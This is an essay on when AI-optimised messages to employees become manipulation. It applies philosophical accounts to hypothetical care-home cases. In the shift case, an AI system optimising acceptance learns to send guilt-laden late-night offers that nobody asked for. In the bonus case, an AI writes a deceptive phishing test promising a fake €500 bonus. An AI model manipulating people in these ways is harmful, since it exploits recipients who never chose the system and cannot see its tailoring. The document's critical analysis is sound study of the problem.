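# When AI-optimised influence on employees and other third parties becomes manipulation

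## Who is influencing whom when an AI writes the message?

Organisations increasingly use AI systems to write messages that try to get someone to join a pension scheme, take on a Sunday shift or finish a security course. The system may also choose among several wordings, tailor each one to its recipient, and keep whichever gets the most people to act. Researchers call the wider practice AI-mediated communication. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites a definition by Hancock and colleagues, under which the term covers any exchange between people in which an intelligent agent alters, expands or writes a message for the sender. That includes a system that writes thousands of personal appeals, and arguably a grammar checker too.

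Most influence of this kind is ordinary. Managers reminded and coaxed their staff long before language models existed. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge much of the influence of AI-generated content to be benign or even beneficial. Influence becomes a problem when a message works by means that the recipient could fairly resent, such as guilt or a false promise. People call that manipulation, usually as an accusation. Whether the word fits, whether the conduct is wrong and whether it is illegal are separate questions.

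### The provider, the operator and the target

The provider is the company that develops the AI system and puts it on the market. The operator is the organisation that uses the system to influence people. The target is the person whose behaviour the operator wants to change, and who usually did not ask for the message. The operator may act through a person, such as a personnel manager who types the request, or through no particular person once the software runs on a schedule.

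EU lawyers use different labels. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines a "deployer" as an organisation that uses a system under its own authority (European Commission, *Article 3*). "Operator" is an umbrella term for providers, deployers, importers and distributors. An employer that builds its own system and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer. There is no matching label for the target. Article 3 mentions "affected persons" in its definition of AI literacy but does not define them, and the European Commission's *Recital 13*, the explanatory note on deployers, adds only that the use of a system "may affect persons other than the deployer".

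Some of the writing on AI ethics has a similar gap. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI agent, the user, the developer and society. This improves on the usual picture of a developer aligning a system with its user, because it covers cases where the system favours one party at another's expense. But a care worker who gets a text from her employer's software is neither its user nor its developer, so the scheme includes her only as a member of society.

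It matters that the target of the message is not the system's user. Users choose to open the app and know roughly what they are dealing with. They can rephrase a question or doubt an answer, and they can often switch to another product if this one serves them badly. The target did not choose the system, and nobody asked whether she wanted it. The operator decides what counts as a good message. This may do her no harm when her interests match the operator's, but when they conflict, the system serves the operator, and she cannot easily stop reading if the sender is her employer.

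She may not know that a system is involved. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) points out that research on AI at work has mostly studied the person who uses the tool. The recipient is often someone else, who can't see the tool's role. The same paper cites a finding by Hwang and colleagues that workers assume clients can recognise AI use, and so disclose it only passively, even when the clients want to be told.

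Recipients do not seem to suspect AI use when nobody mentions it. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) ran an online experiment in which 647 people in the United States imagined receiving an email in one of four personal or professional situations. The researchers told some participants that the sender had written it unaided, some that AI had generated it and some that AI might have, and told the rest nothing about how it was written. Those who knew that AI had written the email thought much worse of the sender. Those told nothing judged the sender almost exactly as if a person had written it, although 46 per cent of the sample had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Even those told that AI might have written the email judged the sender too generously.

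The situations were hypothetical, and the researchers measured opinions of the sender rather than willingness to do what an email asks. Readers may also have grown warier since. Still, the penalty for disclosure gives senders a reason to keep quiet about using AI, and recipients are poor at recognising AI text unaided. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people who had talked for five minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, mistook its text for a human's 77 per cent of the time.

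### Persuasion, coercion and the ground between them

*Manipulation*, an encyclopedia entry (Todd, 2013), contrasts two people who both want Valerie's money. Rick, a charity worker, gives her what he takes to be the moral reasons for helping people in need. This is rational persuasion, which means influencing someone by offering reasons that they can assess and reject. Cody tells her "your money or your life". This is coercion, which means influencing someone by force or by a threat that leaves no reasonable alternative. The category matters in practice because coercion invalidates a person's consent and can excuse what she does under it (Kiener, *Coercion*).

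Much everyday influence fits neither description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. He has run out of reasons and is unwilling to use force, but he can still exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty about her plan, nag her, warn her that her friends will scorn her, or sulk until she gives in. Most people would call at least some of these tactics manipulation.

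The encyclopedia takes an older example, which is closer to working life, from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's history of informed consent. A patient is not convinced that he should take a drug, but his doctor has made it clear that she will be upset if he refuses, and he wants to stay on good terms with her. He could say no, but it would be awkward. An employee is in much the same position when the people who control her rota and pay ask her to do something, even if they ask politely and mention no consequences. The philosopher Joel Feinberg put such cases on a spectrum of force, which runs from outright compulsion through coercion to manipulation, persuasion, enticement and simple requests. He drew the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act somewhere around manipulation or persuasion, without saying exactly where.

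The middle ground between rational persuasion and coercion also includes influence that hardly anyone minds. Todd's example is a man who wears cologne on a date. He hopes to attract and offers no reasons, yet few people would accuse him of manipulation. So manipulation can't be defined as all influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. A safer description adds that the influence is open to a characteristic moral objection. Philosophers disagree about whether that objection is that the influence is hidden, that it tricks the target, or that it pressures her.

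The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" for a change in how a choice is presented that predictably steers behaviour without removing options or much altering their costs. Congiu and Moscati (2022), in *A Review of Nudges*, quote their further condition that a nudge be "easy and cheap to avoid". A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level is nudging. The definition does not cover how the change affects people's thinking, so a message can be a nudge whether or not it manipulates. For example, a surgeon can describe an operation as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate. The patient's options are the same either way, and philosophers still argue over whether a surgeon who picks the wording for its effect is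 manipulating the patient.

Even if they agreed that the surgeon manipulates, they would still have to decide whether she does wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first issue the identification question (which influences are manipulative?) and the second the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). The answer to each constrains the answer to the other. If someone defines manipulation as every influence besides coercion and rational persuasion, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong, then nobody may ever influence anyone except by argument. Even wearing cologne or dressing up for a job interview would be wrong. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, so we have to reject either the definition or the claim that manipulation is always wrong.

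Todd describes a more moderate position, on which manipulation, unlike taking a walk, is wrong unless the person doing it has an excuse or a justification. Philosophers often make a similar point by calling an act pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong to some degree, though other considerations may outweigh it. Someone who holds this view of manipulation can admit that a message was manipulative and still defend sending it. Good aims alone do not make a message non-manipulative. According to *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), persuasion aimed at healthier behaviour or better learning may still use manipulative means.

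### Three cases at one employer

A hypothetical company in an EU country runs care homes and employs 2,000 people. It is the operator of a general-purpose AI system, which it licenses from a provider and uses to write to its staff. None of the messages mentions AI. One recipient is Ruth, a care assistant with two children.

In the pension case, the company offers staff an optional pension scheme. It matches every euro an employee pays in, and anyone who joins can leave again. Six hundred employees, including Ruth, have not joined. The case assumes that joining would leave them all better off in the long run, and that the company would gain nothing, since its contributions are a cost. The personnel department gives the AI system each person's age, pay and family circumstances, and asks it to word a monthly reminder so that the person is as likely as possible to sign up. The system receives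 no data on who then does so. A manager approves the wording. Ruth's reminder includes a question about whether she wants her children to have to support her when she is old, with the link to the form directly underneath. It contains no false statement. The case tests whether influence can be manipulative, and whether it can be wrong, when the target gains from it.

*Behavioural messages amplify tax incentives* reports a trial of reminders like Ruth's, comparing nine messages about the tax benefits of voluntary pension contributions with no reminder. The reminders raised the likelihood of contributing by 10.49 per cent and average contributions by 14.75 per cent in the week before the deadline. Most of the wordings drew in more contributors, but one that appealed to the security of the reader's family also raised the size of individual contributions, from €868 to €1,009. The trial did not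 test AI-written reminders, though the pensions industry is moving towards them. In *Can AI break the pensions engagement deadlock?*, Marchant (2026) reports the trade body Pensions UK as saying that schemes already deploy AI.

In the shift case, the company struggles to fill night and Sunday shifts. The shifts pay the normal rate, and staff may turn down any offer without penalty. When nobody accepts, the company has to hire agency workers at a higher price, so every acceptance saves it money. When Ruth accepts, she loses a Sunday that she would rather spend at home. Her managers have given the AI system only the goal of raising the share of offers that staff accept. The system drafts several versions of each offer, sends them at different hours, records who agrees, and sends each person more of what has worked on them before. After two months, most of Ruth's offers arrive late in the evening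 and tell her, truthfully, that her colleagues will be short-handed without her. Nobody at the company asked for messages that make people feel guilty, and no manager reads the results.

This case tests whether it matters who benefits, because the operator gains while the target bears the burden. It also tests whether manipulation can occur without anyone intending it, because the wording came from optimisation, the automatic selection of whatever message scores best on a chosen measure. Software for this job is already on sale. Enginehire's *AI Scheduling Agent for Staffing & Care Agencies* advertises an agent that calls and texts carers and "keeps reaching out to available caregivers until the shift is accepted". Workday's *Meet Workforce Management Agent* (2026) describes a more supervised product, which recommends replacements for a shift and asks managers to approve them.

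In the bonus case, the company's security team wants to prepare staff for phishing, in which criminals use fraudulent emails to steal passwords and money. It uses a phishing simulation, a fake phishing email that an organisation sends to its own staff to test or train them. The team asks the AI system to write one that people will find hard to resist, and approves the draft. Ruth receives an email, apparently from the payroll office, that promises a €500 Christmas bonus to everyone who logs in and confirms their details by Friday. There is no bonus. Ruth earns little more than the minimum wage, and €500 would matter to her. If she follows the link and enters her password, the page discards what she typed, tells her that the email was a test and starts a ten-minute lesson. The security team records her name, but nobody disciplines her. The company discloses in its staff handbook that it runs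 such tests, but not when it runs them or what the emails may promise.

Unlike Ruth's pension reminder and shift offers, which contain no lies, the bonus email is entirely false. But its purpose is protective, since a real attack could hurt the company, its residents and Ruth herself. The question is whether the lesson can justify the deception, and whether it matters that criminals would use the same bait.

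AI systems can write such emails. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a flattering invitation to join a research project, which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from an AI-written profile of its target. In February 2026 the security-training firm KnowBe4 (2026) announced an agent that creates, schedules and manages personalised phishing tests for individual employees. According to KnowBe4's *Introducing the AIDA Orchestration Agent*, the software also selects whom to test and which type of attack to use, "all without manual intervention". An employer using such a product could send Ruth a false promise of money that no one on its staff had chosen.

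## What separates manipulation from persuasion?

The bonus email deceives Ruth, so most people would readily call it a trick. The shift offers she receives are harder to classify, because they contain no lies and she can see that the company wants her to say yes. Whether they are manipulative depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation and has defended two of the rival accounts, sorts most definitions into three families, in which the manipulator bypasses the target's reason, tricks her, or pressures her.

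Two versions of a shift offer show how definitions of manipulation differ. In the first, Ruth reads "Only two places left for Sunday", which is false because nine shifts are open and nobody is competing for them. In the second, she reads "Your team will be short on Sunday", which is true and makes her feel guilty. Most definitions of manipulation cover the first message, but only some cover the second.

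### Influence that the target cannot see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, in which the influencer acts intentionally and covertly and exploits some vulnerability in how the target makes decisions. Influence is covert only if the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it, even if she tried to work out what was moving her.

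On this view, persuasion and coercion are both visible to the person being influenced. Cody can't rob Valerie with a threat she doesn't understand. A manipulated person learns what influenced her only afterwards, if at all, and then feels played.

The definition works best for influences that people rarely notice. Diners reach for the fruit at eye level without asking why it is there, and Susser and colleagues call that arrangement plausibly manipulative. They don't say the same of a nutrition label, which encourages people to slow down and think. The definition also covers lies. Someone who wants his partner to clean the house can falsely tell her that her mother is coming to visit, and she then cleans for what seems to her a good reason. The definition also explains why people connect manipulation with a loss of autonomy: it is hard to reflect critically on an influence you haven't noticed.

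Nagging and guilt trips suggest that manipulation need not be hidden. When a teenager keeps asking for a new phone, he conceals nothing, and his parents know exactly what he is doing when they give in. People on the receiving end of a guilt trip often know it too. Noggle (1996) had already observed in a footnote to *Manipulative Actions* that someone may be well aware that another person is tempting her or playing on her emotions, and the tactic may still succeed.

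Susser and colleagues reply that open guilting is usually a failed attempt at covert influence. Once the target recognises the influence, they argue, it becomes one more thing she considers when she decides. They would still call a person who often does this manipulative, because he often tries to manipulate, but they would say he had succeeded only if his target was unaware of it. This account fits a clumsy flatterer better than it fits the teenager, who isn't trying to hide anything. The teenager's parents can see the influence clearly and still find it hard to resist, and they give in because they are worn out rather than confused.

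Other philosophers think that what a manipulator hides is his purpose. Radim Belohrad holds that a manipulator always presents intentions that differ from his real ones. Gregory Whitfield holds that a manipulator uses methods that obscure his intentions and let him deny them. Iago fits this view, since his scheme depends on Othello believing he is a friend. But when a group of adolescents urges another to smoke, both the pressure and its purpose are obvious, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that such tactics work only when the people using them could deny their intentions.

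### Going round reason, or getting in its way

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) rejects what he describes as the closest thing to a dominant view of manipulation, that manipulators either bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. By these he means, roughly, people's abilities to revise their beliefs logically, weigh their options against what they value, and act on the result. Persuasion works through the target's reason, which makes it natural to suppose that manipulation works some other way.

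Taken literally, bypassing reason would mean making people act without any thought. The usual example is a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink. Real subliminal messages are almost certainly far less powerful, but one that worked this way would clearly be manipulation. On this reading, however, hardly anything else would count. None of Irving's ten tactics for changing Tonya's mind would qualify, because she thinks about every one of them.

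Gorin supports the objection with the example of Jones, a political candidate. Jones needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he quotes Scripture at public appearances, although he very much doubts that God exists. If they vote for him as a result, he has plausibly manipulated them. Yet his strategy depends on their reasoning, because it works only if they infer from the quotations that he is like them and conclude that they have a reason to support him.

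One response is to loosen the definition to cover any non-rational influence on a decision, though plenty of such influence looks innocent. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". But it would be odd to call graphic pictures of what smoking does manipulative, even though they may tell a smoker nothing new. It would be just as odd to say this of someone who asks "how would you feel if he did that to you?", which appeals to imagination as much as to argument. We could broaden our idea of reason to include fitting emotions, but then we need to know which emotions are fitting, which is close to the question we started with.

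The other half of the view, that manipulators subvert reason, is more useful. Sometimes they put the target in a state of mind that prevents clear thinking, as officials do in another of Gorin's cases when they frighten the public before introducing a security bill. At other times they leave the target's state of mind unchanged and rely on a bias that was already there. Gorin imagines a Dr Rasmussin, who has already decided not to give a very ill ninety-year-old an expensive treatment for one of her lesser ailments. He doesn't want to hurt her by saying he thinks it futile, so he gives her the death rate instead of the survival rate, and she "refuses" a treatment he was never going to provide.

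On Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a manipulator intentionally interferes with the target's efforts to respond to her reasons for action, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. In Renzo's view, the manipulator uses the target's reasoning rather than bypassing it. Dr Rasmussin's case fits this account well because he needs his patient to weigh the risk, and he gives her the figure in the form that will lead her to weigh it badly.

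To apply this account, we have to know what someone's reasons are, and there are several ways to decide what counts as a reason. Ruth has a prudential reason to stay at home on Sunday, because she wants to rest and be with her children. She may also have a moral reason to help her colleagues. If only her own interests count, a message that gets her to go to work has led her to act against her reasons. If her colleagues' needs count too, the same message may have helped her see what she ought to do. The encyclopedia treats this as an unanswered question for the whole approach, and until someone answers it, the account can't settle the cases that people argue about.

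In a harder case from Gorin, a man plans to tell an acquaintance an outrageous lie in two months' time. To earn her trust, he spends the interval giving her sensible advice and sound arguments. Then he has to leave the country, and he never tells the lie. Everything he told her was true, and she had good reason to trust him, yet Gorin thinks that he was manipulating her all along and that she could fairly say so if she later read his journal. Gorin concludes that one person can manipulate another using only good reasons. A defender of Renzo could answer that the man was only preparing to manipulate her. That seems fair, but the same answer is less convincing for another of Gorin's cases, in which a politician argues soundly for popular policies that she doesn't care about, solely to win power for an unpopular one that she keeps quiet about, and her plan succeeds.

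### Trickery

Another family of definitions starts from lying, the plainest way to manipulate someone. Noggle extends the idea from beliefs to desires and emotions. He pictures all three as levers, and a manipulator tries to move one of them away from its ideal setting. A person's beliefs should be true, and the ones she attends to should be relevant to the matter at hand. Her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should suit the situation and make a fact stand out only as much as it matters.

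Manipulation covers a wide range of conduct. Iago gives Othello a false belief about his wife and a jealousy that would be appropriate only if the belief were true. Noggle also gives a milder example, in which Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. He tells no lies, and she already knows what he would prefer, but he wants her to feel sorry for him and give his preference more weight than she should.

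The same technique can be manipulative when one person uses it and innocent when another does. Someone who describes starving children in painful detail so that a listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves is using moral persuasion. A fraudster could use the same words to make people feel that giving to his fake charity was their most urgent duty. Noggle's view can explain this difference, which no list of forbidden techniques can do, and he regards that as its main advantage.

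Noggle defines the ideal settings by what the influencer thinks it would be right for the target to believe, want or feel. This keeps manipulation parallel to lying, since a person who says something false but sincerely believes it is not lying. It also means that the influencer can always know whether he is manipulating. But the definition has some strange implications. For example, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear would not be manipulating anyone, because he thinks the fear is warranted. Noggle accepts this result, but says that the racist commits a different serious wrong, which may be worse than manipulation.

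Other defenders of the trickery view do not accept this. Jason Hanna holds that the state of mind induced in the target must actually be faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of it. Anne Barnhill, in a 2014 chapter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on the point. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the ideals for them. Her definition adds that the ways the person falls short must typically be against their self-interest, or likely to be so in the circumstances.

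Peer pressure is the standard counterexample to all of these. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes Taylor, who needs a cheap place to stay in an expensive city and ends up in a student fraternity where everyone drinks heavily. He hates drinking but feels he has to join in to keep his room. Klenk's other example is a husband who cooks badly and tells his wife he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat his lunch. Neither target has an obvious false belief or unfitting emotion. If Taylor will lose his room unless he drinks, he understands his position correctly.

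The sulking case is open to a similar doubt. Gretel might give in because she now overrates Hansel's wishes, as Noggle supposes. She could just as well give in because she accurately expects an evening with a sulking Hansel to be miserable. Hansel's behaviour looks the same in both cases, and it would be surprising if only the first were manipulation.

### Pressure

Faden, Beauchamp and King treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In their view, a patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting his doctor is manipulated, because her role and authority make it hard for him to refuse. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) argue that pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

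On the pressure view, the central cases of manipulation are peer pressure, nagging and emotional blackmail, which are hard to explain as trickery. Each attaches an unpleasant consequence to refusing. Taylor would lose his room if he refused, and the parents would have to hear about the phone again the next day.

Iago manipulates Othello by misdirecting him, without penalising him for ignoring what he is told. Misdirection need not involve pressure, so Iago is a counterexample to the claim that all manipulation is pressure. Most philosophers who explain manipulation in terms of pressure would accept this, because they claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. On their view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, non-coercive pressure is sufficient for manipulation but perhaps not necessary.

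Even that weaker claim is doubtful. A library that fines readers for late books puts pressure on them that falls well short of coercion, but nobody would say that it manipulates them. Joel Rudinow, who wrote one of the first philosophical analyses of manipulation in 1978, counts pressure as manipulative only when the influencer directs it at some supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. The library's fine doesn't meet this condition, because it applies to everyone alike. A person who plays on someone's dread of being disliked, because he expects her to give way, does meet it.

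Another question is whether arranging someone's circumstances counts as manipulating them. In Rudinow's example, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer, who believes him and takes him to hospital. The psychiatrist doesn't believe him, but her hospital's rules oblige her to admit anyone the police bring in as suicidal. The man has deceived the officer, but he has only arranged the psychiatrist's situation so that she has to do what he wants. Claudia Mills prefers to reserve the word "manipulation" for influence on the target's mind. This distinction is awkward to apply at work because a manager can do both. If he deliberately understaffs the Sunday rota and then truthfully tells Ruth that her team is short, he has changed her circumstances in order to change how she feels.

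### One definition, or none

Some manipulation looks like trickery and some looks like pressure, so the easy solution is to define manipulation as either one. Rudinow's final definition does roughly this, requiring either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. It covers far more cases than either half alone, but it doesn't explain why we use a single word for two such different things. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation mixes elements of coercion and deception. It often does, as when someone who applies peer pressure exaggerates how much the peers will disapprove. But people can also apply peer pressure without misleading anyone, or misdirect someone without pressuring her.

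Noggle's more ambitious Mistake Account, from his 2025 book, now holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery leads the target to adopt a faulty state of mind, as before. Pressure leads her to act against her own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. A father who believes that his son should not have the phone, but buys it to end the nagging, has made a mistake by his own standards. The account explains, without the disjunction, why nagging can succeed with someone who fully recognises the tactic.

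The weak point of the pressure view is its claim that pressure works through weakness of will. Noggle's own entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether that claim will convince people. Taylor's case seems to be a problem for it. If he thinks it over and decides that a cheap room is worth some unpleasant evenings, his will is not weak, because he has chosen the best of a bad set of options. The patient who takes the drug to stay on good terms with his doctor may have done the same. Noggle could deny that these two are victims of manipulation and say that they have only accepted terms that someone else unfairly set. But then he gives up some of the examples that made the pressure view attractive.

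Other philosophers look for what all manipulation has in common in the influencer, such as carelessness about whether their methods reveal reasons (Klenk's view) or a vice of excessive influence (Marcia Baron's). Shlomo Cohen thinks the search for a definition is a mistake. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025), a chapter of his book on the subject, he argues that rational persuasion and non-argumentative influence are often two aspects of the same act. "Your team will be short" illustrates this, because it gives Ruth a reason and also makes her feel bad, and nobody could remove the second effect while keeping the first.

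In the next chapter, *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that no single criterion is necessary and a case is more typical the more criteria it meets. He lists ten criteria. Two concern the kind of intention behind the influence and its intensity. Six concern whether the influencer gets into the target's head, exploits a psychological vulnerability, bypasses or subverts her rational control, conceals what he is doing, acts for his own sake, or makes her a pawn in some larger plan. The last two are the effect on the target and how unexpected that sort of influence is in the setting. For Cohen, a metaphor ties the cases together, since to call something manipulation is to see one person as operating another like a machine.

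This account makes good sense of the disagreements so far. Iago meets nearly all of the criteria, while the nagging teenager meets only some, and each of the simpler accounts treats a few of the criteria as the full set. Cohen would probably say that there is no boundary between manipulation and persuasion, but a scale without one is of limited help to someone deciding whether to send a message.

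In a later piece on online manipulation (2022), Barnhill recommends spending less effort on the label. She argues that for many practical purposes it is more useful to identify the feature of an influence that provoked the accusation, and to ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. This is sound advice for a personnel department, because two managers who agree that a message is false don't need to argue over whether it is also manipulative. But it doesn't help anyone who has to apply a rule that contains the word. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also doubts that a precise definition exists, but he suggests that a law can manage with an approximate one if it picks out the forms of manipulation that governments ought to regulate.

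### Two messages about one Sunday

To apply the accounts to Ruth, suppose that a rota manager chooses both messages himself, leaving aside for now what changes when software chooses them. He knows from the company's records that lines like these have worked on her before. If she declines, the company will pay for an agency worker who won't know the residents, and the regular team will still be one short. The second message does not mention the agency.

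| Account | "Only two places left" (false) | "Your team will be short" (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulation | Not if Ruth sees how the appeal works; arguably yes if the hidden tailoring is what moves her |
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Interference with reasons | Manipulation | Only if the manager means the guilt to distort her response to her reasons |
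| Trickery | Manipulation | On Noggle's version, only if the manager thinks the guilt is more than the facts warrant |
| Pressure | No verdict: the fault is a lie | Yes, if guilt counts as a cost and he is playing on a weakness |
| Mistake | Manipulation | Only if her guilt is misplaced or she gives in against her own judgement |
| Cluster concept | Close to a typical case | Less typical; a matter of degree |
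| Barnhill's advice | Object to the lie | Object to the omission, or to the use of her past responses |

In the first column, the false message does not count as manipulation on the literal bypassing view, because Ruth does think about it. She reasons, sensibly enough, that if the shifts are going fast, she had better answer before asking anyone to mind the children. As in the Election case, this result is a problem for the view and does not vindicate the message. The pressure view gives no verdict because the manager has not attached any penalty to refusing. Ruth's hurry comes entirely from the false belief, so even if it is a kind of pressure, there would be nothing to object to without the lie.

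The accounts disagree about the second message for several reasons. Susser and colleagues focus on what Ruth can see. She can see the sentence, and most adults know what "your team will be short" is meant to make them feel. She can't see the record of her earlier replies, or that the manager picked this sentence because it works on her in particular. The influence is open if we consider only the words but hidden if we consider the strategy, and a person who knew about the strategy would probably read the words differently. The second reading seems closer to what Susser and colleagues mean, since they say that guilting is covert as long as the target is not conscious of the manipulator's strategy. Their longer paper, *Online Manipulation* (2019), also lists "Algorithmically-Nudged Labor" among its cases of troubling influence.

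On the reasons-interference, trickery and mistake accounts, something must go wrong in Ruth's deliberation, but the accounts differ on what. On Noggle's 1996 view, the answer depends on what the manager believes. If he sincerely thinks that a good carer should feel responsible for her colleagues on a Sunday, he is appealing to her conscience. If he thinks that staffing is the company's job and that she owes nobody her day off, but finds guilt useful, he is manipulating her. On Hanna's version of trickery, the answer depends on whether the guilt really is excessive, so a sincere manager could still be manipulating her. On the Mistake Account, how Ruth decides also matters. Suppose that her guilt is proportionate. If she considers the matter and decides to help, she has made no mistake. If she concludes that she ought to stay at home, but accepts at eleven at night because she can't bear the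 guilt, she has made one.

The practical difference between Renzo's account and these is that he counts getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason as manipulation. So even if Ruth ought to go in, her manager may still have manipulated her if he got her there by making her afraid of looking selfish, when the residents' needs would have been reason enough.

On pressure accounts, whether the request is manipulative depends on whether guilt counts as pressure. The company doesn't penalise anyone for declining, so if Ruth refuses, she faces only her own feelings and whatever her colleagues say on Monday. If every bad feeling counted, a colleague who mentioned that she would be on her own on Sunday would be manipulating Ruth too, which can't be right. Rudinow's condition separates the two cases because the manager has looked up what Ruth gives in to, while the colleague is describing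 her day.

Some items on Cohen's list point towards manipulation, since the manager exploits a vulnerability and acts for the company's sake, and Ruth loses her Sunday. But the appeal is fairly transparent, and care home workers expect their managers to ask for help with the rota. The message therefore resembles standard manipulation in some ways and ordinary staff management in others, which is roughly how most people see it.

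Barnhill's approach draws attention to an omission that is easy to miss in the other rows. The second message is true, but it leaves out the agency worker, and Ruth would presumably feel less guilty if she knew about her. Breakey (2023) discusses a milder example, in which Anna gives Bob accurate and relevant reasons for a conclusion she believes but deliberately withholds facts that she thinks would mislead him. Breakey argues that even this is a kind of manipulation. People may disagree about Anna, since she is trying to keep Bob out of error. The manager does not have that excuse, because the fact he omits would help Ruth judge how much her team needs her.

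### Where most accounts meet

On most of these accounts, a message is not manipulative simply because it stirs an emotion. A true message can still be manipulative. Gorin and Breakey argue this directly. On the trickery view, true statements can manipulate by distracting or misleading, and on the pressure view, manipulation does not require falsehood.

A deliberate lie on which the target's decision rests is manipulation on nearly every account, and the two exceptions in the table offer little defence of lying. For other kinds of influence, the test on most accounts is distortion, which means that the target gives some consideration more or less weight than it deserves because of a false belief, an inflated feeling or an exploited bias. The accounts differ on who decides how much weight is right, which explains most of the conditional entries in the second column.

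Many of these philosophers also emphasise how a manipulator treats reasons. Mills describes the manipulator as interested in reasons as "causal levers", and Gorin adds that a manipulator will use a good reason if it works better than a bad one. Cohen's machine metaphor makes the same point. How much of this anyone must have in mind is a separate dispute, but it is hard to describe a sender as giving reasons if they would have used any other sentence that got the same result.

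On most views, concealment makes a charge of manipulation more serious, though only the hidden-influence account requires it. A penalty for refusing likewise makes the charge more serious, and it matters most when the sender has aimed it at a known weakness. Neither is visible in the wording, so to judge whether "Your team will be short on Sunday" manipulated Ruth, a reader would also need to know what the manager left out, why he chose that sentence for her, and what happens to carers who decline.

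## Is manipulation wrong when it helps the person?

Suppose the company's AI system drafts a new line for the pension reminder, "Join by Friday to get the company's €40", and a personnel manager approves it. The line is true, because Friday is the cut-off for this month's payroll and anyone who misses it loses this month's matching contribution. But there is a cut-off every month, and the manager knows that most readers will think the offer is about to close. Ruth, who has been meaning to look into the scheme for a year, thinks so and signs up on Thursday night. As before, she gains from joining and the company does not.

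On most definitions this is manipulation, because the manager gets Ruth to join through a false belief. It is also paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism proposes three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and the person acting does so only because he believes it will be good for her. The entry counts lying, and withholding information she has a right to, as clear cases of interference. The shift offers fail the third condition, since the company sends them to save money. The manager has no such motive, so if he wrongs Ruth, the reason can't be selfishness or a bad result.

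### Absolute, pro tanto and defeasible wrongness

The strictest position is that manipulation is always wrong, whatever good it does. It rules out special pleading and resembles Kant's notorious position on lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who can manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Hardly anyone thinks he should let the bomb go off. The example is also a problem for definitions of manipulation as wrongful influence. Allen Wood also objects to such definitions, arguing that a moral argument should point to facts that give us a reason to condemn something, and that a word that already means "wrong" can't do that.

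If manipulation is only pro tanto wrong, the lives saved outweigh the wrong done to the terrorist. But the wrong still counts, so an interrogator who could get the location honestly ought to do so. That seems right about interrogators, but less so about games. A footballer who sends the goalkeeper the wrong way has nothing to regret, and it would be strange to say he should have scored honestly if he could.

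Defeasible wrongness, which philosophers usually call prima facie wrongness, fits the footballer's case better. On this view there is a presumption against manipulation, but some situations cancel it completely, leaving no wrong to be outweighed. The interrogator's case is harder for this view, because if the terrorist's crime cancels the presumption, the interrogator has no moral reason to prefer an honest method, even one that is just as quick.

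Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, describes the difference as one between exceptions, which outweigh a wrong, and exemptions, which cancel it. Marcia Baron has defended a view that allows for both. On this view, some settings, such as games and the theatre, exempt manipulation altogether, while everywhere else it is pro tanto wrong and needs a good enough justification. This seems the most plausible of the options. The personnel manager has no exemption, because a notice from the pay office is not a contest of wits that Ruth agreed to enter, so he has to show that the benefits are large enough to justify the manipulation.

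Sophie Gibert would resist even this much. She imagines a police negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. Nobody owes the man an apology afterwards, and she takes this as a sign that the manipulation was not wrong to any degree. Parmer replies that nobody owes him an apology for arresting him either, yet locking people up is plainly wrong unless something special justifies it. The hostage taker has forfeited a protection that other people still have, including Ruth, who has only been slow to fill in a form.

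### Harm and mistakes

The worst manipulation does obvious harm, such as keeping people in abusive relationships or getting them to sign exploitative contracts. But if harm were the only thing that made manipulation wrong, manipulation that helps its target would not be wrong at all, and few philosophers, if any, believe that. The long debate over well-meant nudges would also have ended as soon as someone showed that they worked. Harm makes manipulation worse, but it can't be what is wrong with the €40 line.

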